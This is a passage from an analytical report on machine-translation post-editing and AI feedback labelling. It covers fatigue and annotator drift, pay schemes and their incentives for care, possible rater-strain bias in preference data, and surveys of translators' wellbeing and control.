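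A better test would randomly assign professionals to post-edit or translate unaided, follow them over full working days, and plant subtle errors throughout the drafts. If the correction rate fell from 60% in the first hour to 50% in the last, the study would need about 390 planted errors in each of those hours for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The errors would have to stay rare, and at two an hour, 20 post-editors would need about ten working days to reach that number. The number needed could differ because some editors catch more errors than others. Unaided translators would have no planted errors to correct, so the researchers would also need to compare tiredness in the two groups.

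### Marking errors or correcting them

A feedback worker who only marks errors avoids most of the typing that correcting them requires. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared marking with correcting in a study of ten students, most of them in translation or interpreting. The students read German machine translations of TED talks. Each marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between marking and correcting for each of 100 more.

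Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one, an estimated 42 seconds more, which implies roughly 10 seconds to mark a sentence and 50 to correct it. Correcting also took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking.

Marking was quicker than correcting, but less consistent. The researchers compared the share of words each student marked or changed in each sentence. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between students was 0.20 for marking and 0.54 for correcting. When students saw the same sentences again, their agreement with their own earlier work averaged 0.52 for marking and 0.82 for correcting.

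Marking can't record a missing word or a wrong word order, which may explain some of the inconsistency. Students who corrected sentences left only 0.3% of them unchanged, compared with 26% when marking, and sometimes rewrote wording that was already adequate. They also overlooked errors of meaning when a sentence had more obvious faults. In one talk, the machine turned the software name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the wrong name stayed in the edited version.

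Kreutzer and colleagues were able to improve a translation system with either kind of feedback. Marking is therefore a cheap source of training data for developers, though they may need marks from several people to compensate for the inconsistency.

It is less clear that marking is easier on the worker. Someone who marks errors at 10 seconds a sentence judges about 360 sentences an hour, while someone who corrects them at 50 seconds a sentence judges 72. Typing corrections may give the worker a rest from making decisions. When the students had the choice, they chose marking for 62% of the sentences, but six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting, even though marking would have earned them more per hour. Their sessions totalled 2 to 4.5 hours, and the paper doesn't report whether accuracy fell over that time.

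### When annotators drift apart

Longer annotation projects offer some evidence of decline. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students, all native speakers of Setswana, as they judged the sentiment of seven batches of about 500 Setswana tweets over roughly ten weeks. Their agreement, on a similar scale, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels to choose from, this means that two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end.

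Speed doesn't explain the fall in agreement. The students got faster mainly between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off. Longer or harder-to-identify tweets didn't have noticeably lower agreement either.

The students also began to give the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, mostly because of two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign of labelling on autopilot, but a change in the tweets could have the same effect. If tweets arrive in random order, the expected run length is

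average run = 1/(1 − sum of the squared label shares)

About 43% of the tweets in the finished dataset are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives 1/(1 − 0.43² − 0.42² − 0.15²), or about 1.6. A batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets would give about 1.9 even if the students read every tweet carefully.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. But labels were also more spread out in the later batches, so the effect of the delay is hard to separate from other changes. Assignments and exams fell in the same weeks and may have left the students busy or tired. The software hid their labels from one another, but students working at the same time could have talked. Scheduling annotators together might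 therefore raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Annotators can get faster with practice without agreeing less. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who identified techniques of social influence became significantly faster, while their agreement barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327. Experts agreed slightly more at the end than at the beginning. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) suggests boredom and fatigue as possible reasons for poorer labels in the second half of a task on offensive language, but the researchers hadn't yet tested for either.

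### Strain as a possible bias in preference labels

Like the bonus for confident answers, a shared state of mind could push many raters towards the same kind of answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to look for such an effect but doesn't report finding one. It focuses mainly on sustained distress, not ordinary tiredness.

They suggest that raters under strain might favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Let *p* be the chance that an unstrained rater prefers the comforting answer, *f* the share of labels that come from strained raters, and *d* the amount by which strain raises the chance. Then:

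observed preference = p + f × d

If *p* is 0.50, *f* is 0.20 and *d* is 0.15, the observed preference is 0.53. A reward model that fits this preference scores the comforting answer higher than the other by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 points. Training towards high scores can magnify that advantage. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

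Raters who share a workplace may also share its strains, so a large workforce may provide less information than its size suggests. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1. Their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation makes an average shift in their labels harder to measure, but not larger.

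The proposed audit has five predictions. One is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their total exposure to distressing content. The others concern finished models:

- Comforting language should be most pronounced in answers to prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest in answers to neutral questions.
- Models from different rating workforces should differ most on emotional prompts.
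- Affected models should spend more of an answer on validation and less on redirecting the user towards help.
- On ambiguous safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models should be more likely to offer support than a formulaic refusal.

The prediction about exposure provides the most direct test, but checking it requires companies' records of who rated what and when. Outsiders can test the other four predictions, but a company could produce the same results by deliberately training its model to be comforting. Evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material, and much less from ordinary preference rating.

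A company's rating records would weaken the hypothesis if they showed that preferences stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, or that individual raters didn't drift during a session. Developers could use the same records to look for ordinary fatigue. They would need to randomize the order of tasks, so that late pairs aren't harder than early ones, and repeat some pairs to see whether raters change their minds.

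### Breaks, task rotation and session limits

The evidence that rest helps is clearest for people watching for rare events. Mackworth found that half-hour rests between half-hour watches prevented the decline in detection. Post-editors and raters do more varied work than watching a dial, so they may be able to go longer without a break. The same schedule would be easy to test on them.

The case for rotating tasks is less direct. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes assigning work according to annotators' mood and fatigue. It cites research finding that repetitive tasks can intensify fatigue and that fatigue reduces attention, vigilance and the ability to make decisions, so it advises against giving people too many annotations of the same type. Variety might relieve boredom, but rotation could also carry strain from one task to another. A worker who moves from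 labelling violent content to comparing answers may still be distressed, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk think distress is one way bias could enter preference labels.

Little evidence supports a specific limit on session length. The students in the studies of error marking and Setswana tweets could pause when they liked, so their results don't show what a compulsory break would have done. A developer could randomly assign raters to one-hour or three-hour sessions and compare how many planted errors each group catches. But shorter sessions would reduce pay for workers who earn by the task unless the developer made up the difference.

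## How the work is paid and what each pay rule rewards

Pay rules affect a worker's income, but they also determine who loses money when a draft is bad and whether a worker can afford to check text that looks right. Many freelance post-editors work for translation agencies, which pass on jobs from clients. An agency can pay a discounted rate per word, apply a scale of discounts based on past translations, pay by the number of edits, or pay by the hour.

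### Discounted word rates

A translator who charges €0.10 a word and translates 400 words an hour earns €40 an hour. If the agency supplies a machine draft and cuts the rate by 40%, to €0.06, the translator has to finish 667 words an hour to earn the same. At 500 words an hour, income falls to €30, although the translator is working 25% faster than before. The speed needed to keep the same hourly income, as a multiple of the old speed, is:

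break-even speed-up = 1/(1 − discount)

| Discount | Break-even speed-up | Words per hour, starting from 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 500 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 667 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 800 |
| 70% | 3.33 | 1,333 |

Terribile found an average speed gain of 66% at TranslateMedia, which would almost exactly offset a 40% discount. But the gain varied widely by language pair. With the same discount and starting speed, a translator who gained 130%, the average for English into French, would earn €55 an hour, while one who slowed by 7%, the average for English into Swedish, would earn €22.

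The agency pays €0.06 a word whether the draft is good or bad, so the translator bears the risk of a bad one. At 667 words an hour, the translator earns €40 and spends 108 seconds on a 20-word sentence. Checking each sentence for another 30 seconds reduces hourly income to about €31, whether or not the extra check finds anything. The translator's main financial reason to check carefully is to avoid losing the client.

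Translators who work fast enough to earn the same per hour at the discounted rate can still earn less over a month. At the old rate, 40,000 words bring in €4,000 for 100 hours of work. At the discounted rate and the break-even speed, they bring in €2,400 for 60 hours. To make up the difference, the translator has to find nearly 27,000 more words of work at the discounted rate, which is hard when work is scarce.

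### Discounts based on past translations

Agencies discounted translators' rates before machine drafts became common. Translation software measures how closely each new sentence matches those in the translation memory, and the agency pays less for closer matches. Translators call these reductions CAT discounts, after computer-assisted translation.

Suppose a 1,000-word manual contains 200 words in sentences that exactly match the translation memory, 300 in sentences similar to earlier ones and 500 in new sentences. If the full rate is €0.10 per word and the agency pays 25%, 60% and 100% of it for these three groups, the translator earns €5 + €18 + €50 = €73.

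An agency can add machine drafts to this scale in two ways. If it pays 60% for the new sentences because they now come with a draft, the translator earns 5 + 18 + 30 = €53. If it instead lowers the basic rate to €0.06 and keeps the same scale, the translator earns only €43.80. The second method also cuts pay for the exact and similar matches, although the machine draft didn't make them easier.

A match score protects the translator to some extent, because the software calculates it before the job starts and a person has approved the stored translation. An ordinary machine draft has no such score, and no one has approved it. But a match can still be wrong in a new context, and the pay for exact matches leaves little time to check. At 25% of the full rate, a translator earns 50 cents for a 20-word sentence, which covers 45 seconds of work at €40 an hour. That is enough time to read the source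 and the translation, but not to research a doubtful term.

### Pay by edit distance

An agency can also wait until the work is finished and pay according to how much the translator changed. In the simplest version, it multiplies the full price of a sentence by the edit rate. If it counts words in the corrected text, the length of the sentence cancels out:

pay = words × rate per word × (edits/words) = rate per word × edits

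At €0.10 a word, the translator earns 10 cents per edit. She earns 30 cents for the corrected filter instruction, which needed three edits, and nothing for a sentence that turns out to be correct, however long it took to check against the source.

Paying per edit can fit the work badly. For the pump sentence in the maintenance manual, a translator makes one edit in three minutes and earns 10 cents, or €2 an hour. For the next sentence, the translator makes four edits in 20 seconds and earns 40 cents, or €72 an hour.

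This rule compensates the translator for extra typing but not for extra thought. It also rewards unnecessary changes, since replacing a good word with a synonym takes a few seconds and earns another 10 cents. This incentive conflicts with the guideline to keep as much of the machine's wording as possible.

A fixed payment for checking would reduce the problem. If the agency paid €0.04 a word plus €0.10 per edit, a correct 20-word sentence would earn €0.80 and the filter instruction would earn €1.10. The translator would still gain from unnecessary edits, so the agency would have to look for them.

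### Hourly pay

With hourly pay, the agency pays for the extra time a bad draft takes, and a careful translator doesn't lose income by opening a manual or rereading the source. The agency also risks that the translator works slowly or reports more hours than they worked. Fast translators may object, because they earn less per job than slow ones at the same hourly rate.

Agencies can limit their risk by capping the hours, but this brings back the incentives of a word rate. An agency that pays €30 an hour and allows one hour for every 600 words pays at most €0.05 a word. Once the translator reaches the limit, any further checking is unpaid.

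| Pay rule | Who loses money if the draft is bad | What can raise the worker's hourly income |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted word rate | The translator | Working faster, including by checking less |
| Discounts based on past translations | The translator, though match scores give some warning | Confirming close matches quickly |
| Edit distance | The agency if the draft needs many edits; the translator if it needs long thought and few edits | Making quick or unnecessary edits |
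| Hourly rate without a limit | The agency | Negotiating a higher rate |
| Hourly rate with a limit | The agency up to the limit, then the translator | Finishing within the limit |

### Rates in Belgium and Switzerland

Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, surveyed freelance translators about their pay, with 176 usable responses from Belgium in the summer of 2024 and 194 from Switzerland between October 2024 and January 2025. They recruited through national translators' associations and social media, and about two thirds of the respondents belonged to a professional association. Earlier surveys suggest that association members tend to charge more or be more satisfied than other translators, so the reported rates may be higher than is typical.

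The table gives median rates, with the number of translators in brackets. It leaves out groups of fewer than five.

| Service | Belgium, agencies | Belgium, direct clients | Switzerland, Swiss agencies | Switzerland, direct clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, per source word | €0.09 (90) | €0.12 (98) | €0.16 (15) | €0.25 (21) |
| Post-editing, per source word | €0.05 (40) | €0.05 (7) | €0.10 (6) | – |
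| Post-editing, per hour | €30 (7) | – | €50 (6) | €98 (25) |
| Revision, per hour | €36 (38) | €45 (38) | €63 (23) | €94 (76) |

At Belgian agencies' median rates, post-editing pays 44% less per word than translation, so translators must post-edit 80% faster than they translate to earn the same per hour. The gap between average rates is about 40%. A Belgian post-editor paid the median word rate would need to finish 600 words an hour to earn €30, which is what the few who are paid by the hour typically get.

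Post-editing doesn't always lower hourly income. Girletti and Lefer's more detailed report on Belgium, *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025), gives average agency rates of €0.09 per word for translation from English into French and €0.05 for post-editing. At TranslateMedia's average speed-up for that language pair, a post-editor would earn 28% more per hour than a translator. But the two groups handled different texts, and TranslateMedia's average came from many jobs of uneven difficulty. These rates may also overstate what post-editors receive, since agencies applied CAT discounts in 64 of the 79 Belgian cases.

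Asked for the best way to charge for post-editing, 59 of 81 Belgian translators and 76 of 94 Swiss ones chose an hourly rate. Many said this accounted for differences in draft quality. Yet Belgian agencies paid by the source word in 63 of 79 cases and by the hour in only nine.

Hourly pay for post-editing is common in Switzerland, where Girletti and Lefer counted it in 44 of 62 relationships with direct clients and in 10 of 28 with agencies. Hourly pay is therefore workable, at least where translators deal with clients themselves. Swiss post-editors have higher incomes than Belgian ones, but they also work much more for direct clients, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the pay rule, the type of client or Switzerland's high prices.

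The level of pay seems to matter more to translators than how it is calculated. About half of the 47 Belgians who gave an opinion on word rates for post-editing were satisfied with that method. But they were unhappy with the rate itself in 48% of the cases where they post-edited for agencies, compared with 34% for translation.

### Lower pay without lower rates

Belgian agencies' average rate for translation has stayed at about €0.10 a word since a 2018 survey by the national association, although inflation has reduced its value. A translator's average pay per word can still fall if agencies move work from translation to post-editing. Post-editing made up an average of 27% of the work of Belgian post-editors who reported how they divided it. With that split, a translator who earns €0.06 a word for post-editing and €0.10 for translation averages about €0.089, 11% less than for translation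 alone. If post-editing rose to half of the work, the average would be €0.08.

This could partly explain why surveys disagree about prices. The European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) is an annual questionnaire that industry associations help to run and anyone in the field can answer. Its 2024 edition, which 919 freelancers answered, was the first to record an overall fall in freelancers' prices. But Girletti and Lefer also cite a 2024 survey by the European Language Council in which about 70% of roughly 600 respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same. A translator whose rate for each service hasn't changed could truthfully give that answer while earning less per word.

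ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) had 1,322 participants, including 654 freelancers and 179 language companies. Freelancers reported falling prices and expected further declines, while companies expected both their own prices and what they pay suppliers to stay fairly stable. The charts compare how many respondents reported increases and decreases, so they don't show how far prices fell. ELIS Research also warns that the answers are opinions and mostly represent freelancers and small to medium-sized companies in Europe.

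In *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) write that reports of reduced work continued in the 2026 edition. They found the same concern in their own survey, which 175 members of Quebec's professional association completed. Less work makes it harder for post-editors to fill the hours that machine drafts save.

Some individual cuts are much larger than the Belgian averages. *How AI has de-skilled translation* (Financial Times, 2026) quotes Petr Čermoch, a subtitle translator, who said one big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video for translation from English into Czech but offered $1.50 for post-editing. At that 70% discount, a translator would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator said agencies handling legal, financial and academic texts had cut per-word rates by about 50%. These accounts come from interviews, so they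 don't show how common such large cuts are.

### The agencies' case for discounts

Agencies have a reasonable argument for paying less per word. If a machine draft halves the time a text takes, paying the full word rate would double the translator's hourly income and leave the client no saving. A discount shares the benefit between them, and an agency that didn't offer one could lose the client to a competitor. In the 2025 ELIS survey, language companies reported that their clients were paying less for post-editing.

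A word rate also lets the agency quote a price before the work starts. With hourly pay, the agency has to estimate how long the work will take, and with edit-distance pay it knows the cost only afterwards. Girletti and Lefer describe a discussion in which eight British language companies considered hourly and edit-distance pay the least useful methods. The companies also acknowledged that word rates have drawbacks for freelancers.

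The agencies' reported margins don't suggest that they kept a growing share of the price. ELIS Research found that gross margins on translation had stayed at 38%. Suppose a client pays €0.16 a word and the freelancer's fee is the agency's only direct cost. The agency keeps about €0.06 and the freelancer gets about €0.10. If the price falls by 40% and the margin stays the same, both get 40% less per word, which leaves the agency with less than €0.04 and the freelancer with about €0.06. However, the margin isn't specific to post-editing, and large agencies, with which freelancers find it hardest to negotiate, were under-represented.

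The argument for sharing the benefit is weakest when the draft saves little time. A flat discount is based on an assumed gain in speed, but the agency doesn't have to prove that its draft saves that much time. An agency could let translators reject a bad draft and charge the full rate, or test a sample before setting the discount.

Who gains from a faster tool depends partly on whether the translator or the client decides to use it. Some translators use machine translation on their own initiative and keep the whole benefit. In Belgium, about 40% of respondents said they had at least occasionally sold post-editing as translation, without telling the client they had used a machine. Girletti and Lefer advise caution about this figure because translators disagreed about what counts as post-editing. A translator who consults a machine for one difficult sentence may not see that as post-editing.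 In the ELIS survey, 69% of freelancers used machine translation on their own initiative, while clients supplied machine drafts for 24% of projects.

### Pay rules for feedback workers

Developers and the companies that recruit for them can pay feedback workers by the task or by the hour. The incentives resemble those of paying translators by the word or by the hour for post-editing, but feedback tasks can vary more in how long they take. If comparing two answers pays $2, a worker who finishes in six minutes earns $20 an hour, while one who spends 18 minutes checking a medical claim earns $6.67 an hour.

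An hourly rate with a time limit for each task has a similar effect. If a worker earns $20 an hour but the system pays for at most 10 minutes per task, a task that takes 15 minutes pays $3.33, or $13.33 an hour. Workers can avoid the loss by guessing or, if the platform allows it, skipping the task. The developer probably needs careful labels most on the hardest comparisons, but it will get the fewest there if many workers skip them.

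Pay per task also rewards guessing as much as knowledge. A doctor might recognize a wrong dosage in three minutes, while a general rater would need 15 minutes to look it up. At $5 a task, the doctor earns $100 an hour and the careful general rater earns $20. But a general rater who guesses after three minutes also earns $100. Developers who need expertise have to verify it separately, through qualifications or tests.

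Unpaid training lowers the real hourly wage, especially on short projects:

real hourly wage = total pay/(paid hours + unpaid hours)

A worker who spends five unpaid hours on training and then works 20 hours at $20 an hour earns $400 for 25 hours, or $16 an hour. If the project ends after five paid hours, the worker earns $10 an hour. If the company instead cuts the rate to $15 halfway through the 20 hours, the worker earns $350, or $14 an hour. A worker who has already done the training may accept the lower rate, because those hours are lost either way. Translators face a milder problem when a client changes the rate, since their training usually remains useful to other clients.

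A single worldwide rate would also be worth more in some countries than in others. Agencies' median per-word rates for post-editing differ by a factor of two even between Belgium and Switzerland. The annotators for HelpSteer3 came from more than 80 countries, with much larger differences in living costs. The same rate may attract specialists in one country and only people with few other options in another. Losing the work would also hurt some annotators more than others, so a company that enforces quality by threatening removal would put unequal pressure on them.

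### Hidden tests and agreement bonuses

A company can mix test questions with known answers into ordinary tasks, then pay bonuses to workers who do well or remove those who do badly. Because workers don't know which tasks are tests, they have a reason to be careful with all of them. The incentive is strong enough if:

share of tests × gain in accuracy × cost of a failed test > cost of careful checking

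Suppose careful checking takes three extra minutes per task, which costs a worker $1 at $20 an hour, and raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 85%. If 5% of tasks are tests, checking pays only if failing a test costs the worker more than $1/(0.05 × 0.15), or about $133. Losing a small bonus won't cost that much, but the risk of losing weeks of work might. Doubling the share of tests halves the required penalty.

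The tests have to be as difficult as the real work. If they contain only obvious errors, a hurried worker passes them and has no reason to look for subtle errors. They also need a reliable answer key. If the key came from raters who had followed a machine's wrong suggestion, the company would penalize the workers who noticed the mistake.

Companies can avoid writing test answers by rewarding agreement between workers, but this also rewards shared mistakes. In the earlier example, 62% of raters chose answer A, which was wrong, because they preferred confident answers. A worker who knows that B is right has a 62% chance of matching another rater by choosing A and a 38% chance by choosing B. With a 50-cent bonus for a match, the worker would earn an average of 31 cents for choosing A and 19 cents for choosing B, so the bonus rewards them for giving an answer they know is wrong.

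Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a scheme in 2013 that is harder to exploit. It pays two workers for agreeing on the same task more often than their answers match across different tasks. Always choosing A no longer helps, because two workers who do so agree just as often across different tasks. But if both choose whichever answer sounds more confident, they still agree more often on the same pair of answers than on different pairs, so the scheme rewards them for judging tone, whether or not they check the facts.

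### Do piece rates make labels worse?

The argument that piece rates lower the quality of AI feedback holds only if workers respond to them by working faster, save time by checking less, and make more errors as a result. The developer must also miss those errors or be unable to correct for them.

The translators' accounts support the first assumption. One translator told the Financial Times about "having to churn out text as quickly as possible" to maintain an hourly income, while still trying not to let any errors through. But people don't always prefer the best-paid option. In the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, some students liked correcting better than marking.

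The longer annotation projects showed that annotators can speed up with practice without agreeing less, so a developer can't identify careless workers from their speed alone.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported in 2009 that higher pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, led people to do more work but not better work. But they found that changing the pay rule did affect quality, with a quota system producing better work for less money than a piece rate. This is direct evidence that piece rates can lower quality, although it comes from simple tasks that required little specialist knowledge.

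Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that bonuses for good work raised quality on some Mechanical Turk tasks but not on others. They concluded that bonuses help only where more effort leads to better answers. A bonus could lead a rater to read a quotation they would otherwise skip, but it may not help a rater who doesn't understand the medicine in the answer they are judging.

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests the same limit, since wrong AI verdicts still misled workers who had the chance to double their pay. The experiment tested a bonus on top of hourly pay, so it doesn't show whether a piece rate would have made the workers less accurate.

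A developer can correct the resulting errors by buying more labels if hurried workers click at random, but not if they share a tendency to choose the answer that sounds more confident. Suppose careful workers prefer the wrong answer 38% of the time and hurried workers prefer it 62% of the time. If half of the workers hurry, the overall preference for the wrong answer is 50%, and the reward model learns to score the right and wrong answers equally.

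Piece rates are most likely to lower label quality when careful checking takes a long time, matters to the result and is hard for the developer to verify. They should do less harm on quick tasks where software or a second person can easily confirm the answer. A fixed price can also work if the developer bases it on the time careful workers need, including time spent checking answers that turn out to be correct.

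The pay surveys on post-editing provide evidence about income but not quality, because they didn't examine the translations. A direct test would randomly assign translators to a word rate or an hourly rate, give them the same drafts with planted errors, and set the rates so that both groups earn about the same on average. If the hourly group caught more errors, the pay rule would be the likely reason. The researchers would also need to record how long the translators worked, since the improvement might cost more than hiring a second person to check the text.

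Low pay could lower quality by driving away skilled workers, even if nobody becomes less careful. Experienced translators told the Financial Times that they were refusing post-editing, and the newspaper reported that less skilled people were taking their place. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a 2022 French survey in which 57% of respondents refused post-editing because they found it uninteresting or too poorly paid. Neither source measured whether the replacements did worse work.

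A developer could check whether a rate cut has driven away its better raters by tracking each worker's results on hidden tests. If the workers who stay are as accurate as before but the overall average falls, the better raters have probably left. Stricter tests for the remaining workers wouldn't bring them back.

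## Control, job satisfaction and wellbeing

Welfare here means how the work affects a person's health, security, skills, autonomy and sense of worth, apart from the rate of pay. A post-editor can earn a good hourly income and still be bored, isolated or worried about the future, or earn little and enjoy the work. The evidence on translators comes mostly from surveys, while the evidence on feedback workers comes mostly from interviews, press investigations and lawsuits, which can show that a problem exists but rarely how common it is.

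### How translators rate their working lives

For *Translators’ Work-Related Quality of Life* (2025), Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues surveyed members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a British professional association. They invited all 2,762 members in August and September 2024 and received 495 responses, of which 381 remained after they removed incomplete answers, in-house translators and non-members.

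On average, the respondents were 54 years old and had 20 years in the profession, and 70% worked in the UK. Post-editing made up 23.5% of their translation work on average. A third did none, and only 18% did it for more than half of their work.

Each respondent rated 60 statements, such as "I enjoy my work", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers combined related statements into scores and compared some of these scores with those of 3,427 academics at nine UK universities.

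| Aspect of working life (3 is neutral) | Translators | UK academics |
|---|---|---|
| Working environment | 4.09 | 3.61 |
| Balance between home and work | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Relations with clients and agencies | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| General wellbeing | 3.52 | 3.44 |
| Absence of stress | 3.35 | 3.11 |
| Control at work | 2.91 | 3.45 |

Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that translators scored low for control because they have too little say in how their work is arranged. Most freelancers choose their own hours and can refuse a job, but they may still have no influence on the deadline, the software or whether the job comes with a machine draft.

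Respondents didn't much like post-editing: their average score was 2.36 for enjoying it and 2.63 for being willing to take it on. The more of it they did, the lower they scored on seven measures, listed here from the strongest link to the weakest: job fit (whether the work uses a translator's skills), relations with clients and agencies, control at work, overall quality of working life, professional network, general wellbeing and the perceived fairness of pay.

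Translators who did more post-editing were more willing to do it and, according to the summary of the findings, enjoyed it more. They also had a better opinion of translation technology in general and considered machine translation more useful.

Sakamoto and colleagues rank the seven negative links but don't publish the correlations, so readers can't tell how strong the links are or how much they differ. In a sample of 381, a correlation of about 0.10 (1.96/√381) is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With a correlation of 0.10, the amount of post-editing would account for 1% of the variation in a score (0.10² = 0.01), compared with 9% for a correlation of 0.30. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the researchers found significant links for nine of the 13 measures they tested, and chance alone would produce fewer than one on average (13 × 0.05 = 0.65).

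### Does post-editing cause the lower scores?

A survey taken at a single point in time can't show whether post-editing makes translators feel less in control, because the loss of control may have come first. A translator who has lost good clients, for example, may accept post-editing because nothing better is available.

Something else could also affect both. Respondents with a larger share of direct clients felt more in control and more fairly paid, and they were less willing to post-edit. Suppose that dependence on agencies has a correlation of 0.4 with the amount of post-editing and −0.4 with control. If nothing else connects the two, the correlation between post-editing and control is:

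0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16

The survey would report this as a significant negative link even if post-editing had no effect at all.

Selection could also hide harm. Translators who can't stand post-editing may refuse it or leave the profession, so those who do a lot of it are probably the most tolerant of it. That could explain why they were more willing to do it, although they may also have learned to like it.

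Following the same translators for several years would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare people whose agencies introduced machine drafts with people whose agencies didn't, and see whose wellbeing changed. Sakamoto and colleagues plan to repeat their survey, which will show trends in the profession, but they would have to match individual respondents to learn how each person fared.

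The findings on career plans are also hard to interpret. About 66% of respondents expected to stay in the profession for at least five years. Since 29% were 60 or older, some of the others may have been planning to retire. Neither enjoyment of post-editing nor willingness to do it was significantly related to these plans. General wellbeing, control at work and the feeling that one's career was successful and sustainable were among the factors most strongly linked to them. Of the 212 people who added comments, 78 mentioned having too little work and 30 were considering a change of career.

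### The terms of work and the tool

Some researchers and professional bodies think translators object less to machine translation than to the terms on which they have to use it. ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026), a summary of the same survey, links lower wellbeing and thoughts of leaving to unclear rates, little control over how work is organized and exclusion from decisions about projects. If these are the causes, an agency could make post-editors happier without changing its software. The survey's full results support the point about control but include no finding on unclear rates.

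Fifty full-time translators in the United States expressed a similar view in 2024 when asked about their future with AI. They mostly expected to lose control to people and companies, such as AI developers and agencies, rather than to the software itself. For them, autonomy meant being able to turn down a job that required a particular tool, switch the tool off and have the final say on the text.

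Some also wanted to be able to override sentences that a machine had approved and locked. If the filter instruction were locked, a post-editor who saw that "warm" should be "hot" could not correct it. Only 25 to 43 people answered each question about the future, but they named specific things that an agency could change.

Tool design can give translators some of this control. In 2023, Vicent Briva-Iglesias, Sharon O'Brien and Benjamin Cowan compared ordinary post-editing with an interactive system. The 15 professional translators in the study preferred the interactive system because they felt more in control, and they worked faster with it.

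Translators' attitudes may also affect their work. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien (2024), in *Pre-task perceptions of MT influence quality and productivity*, asked 11 legal translators for their opinions of machine translation before 13 post-editing sessions, ten of them interactive. An expert then scored the translations. Fluency correlated with trust in machine translation (0.36) and with seeing it as a threat to the profession (−0.37). Boredom with post-editing made no measurable difference. Translators who said they liked post-editing produced slightly less fluent texts (−0.21).

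The reported p-values (0.0001 for trust and threat) appear to be calculated as if the 143 texts were independent, although only 11 people produced them. With 11 independent observations, a correlation of 0.36 would have a p-value of about 0.12, so it could easily be chance. Better translators may also trust the machine more because they are confident of catching its mistakes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that changing translators' attitudes would improve their texts.

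The order of the seven links in the ITI survey suggests that both the terms and the task matter. Job fit came first, relations with clients second, control at work third and the fairness of pay last. Relations with clients and control depend largely on the terms, but if poor terms were the whole problem, pay would probably rank higher. Some translators may find post-editing a poor use of their skills even when the terms are good.

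### Skills and professional identity

Translators worry that post-editing will erode their skills. In *Love's labour's found*, Penet, Walker and Lambert analysed answers from 216 UK freelancers surveyed in October 2023. Of 174 comments about using their skills and having discretion over their work, 49% were negative and 45% positive. The positive ones often mentioned variety and creativity. But all 18 comments about how this would change were negative, and in most of them the translator feared that post-editing would take over.

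These figures count comments, not people, and the researchers sorted the comments into categories that the questionnaire hadn't asked about. The figures measure how translators feel about their skills, and neither this survey nor ITI's tested whether their translating had become worse.

Researchers could test this by having translators translate unaided before they start post-editing and again two years later, then asking reviewers to compare the translations without knowing which came first. In a comparable medical study from 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. Other changes at the centres could have contributed, but the drop makes the translators' fear more plausible.

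Translators can also keep all their skills and still feel that the job is no longer translation. Some of the American translators described writing the first draft as translation itself, and one expected humans to become proofreaders. In the ITI survey, fellows, who hold the association's highest grade, were the least willing to post-edit (1.97), while affiliates were neutral (3.00). Willingness also began to fall after about ten years in the profession. Experienced translators may identify more strongly with the older way of working, or they may have enough other work to refuse post-editing.

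Penet and colleagues found that 69% of translators considered their work fulfilling and 53% were satisfied with their working conditions, although 72% said conditions had deteriorated. Translators particularly valued control over their working hours, but 40% felt they had little or no control over their working conditions. Asked about translation as a career, 48% said they were unlikely to recommend it. Translators commonly complained about tight deadlines and isolation, while good relationships with colleagues and professional associations helped.

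### Insecurity, monitoring and secrecy in feedback work

Some ITI members who were leaving translation or looking for extra income mentioned work as linguistic analysts for AI developers. That work may not be more secure than translation. In September 2025, *WIRED* reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs the month before. They worked through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, and were laid off during a dispute over pay and working conditions. The same month, *Business Insider* reported that xAI had dismissed at least 500 people who trained its chatbot, Grok, as it shifted from general tutors to specialists.

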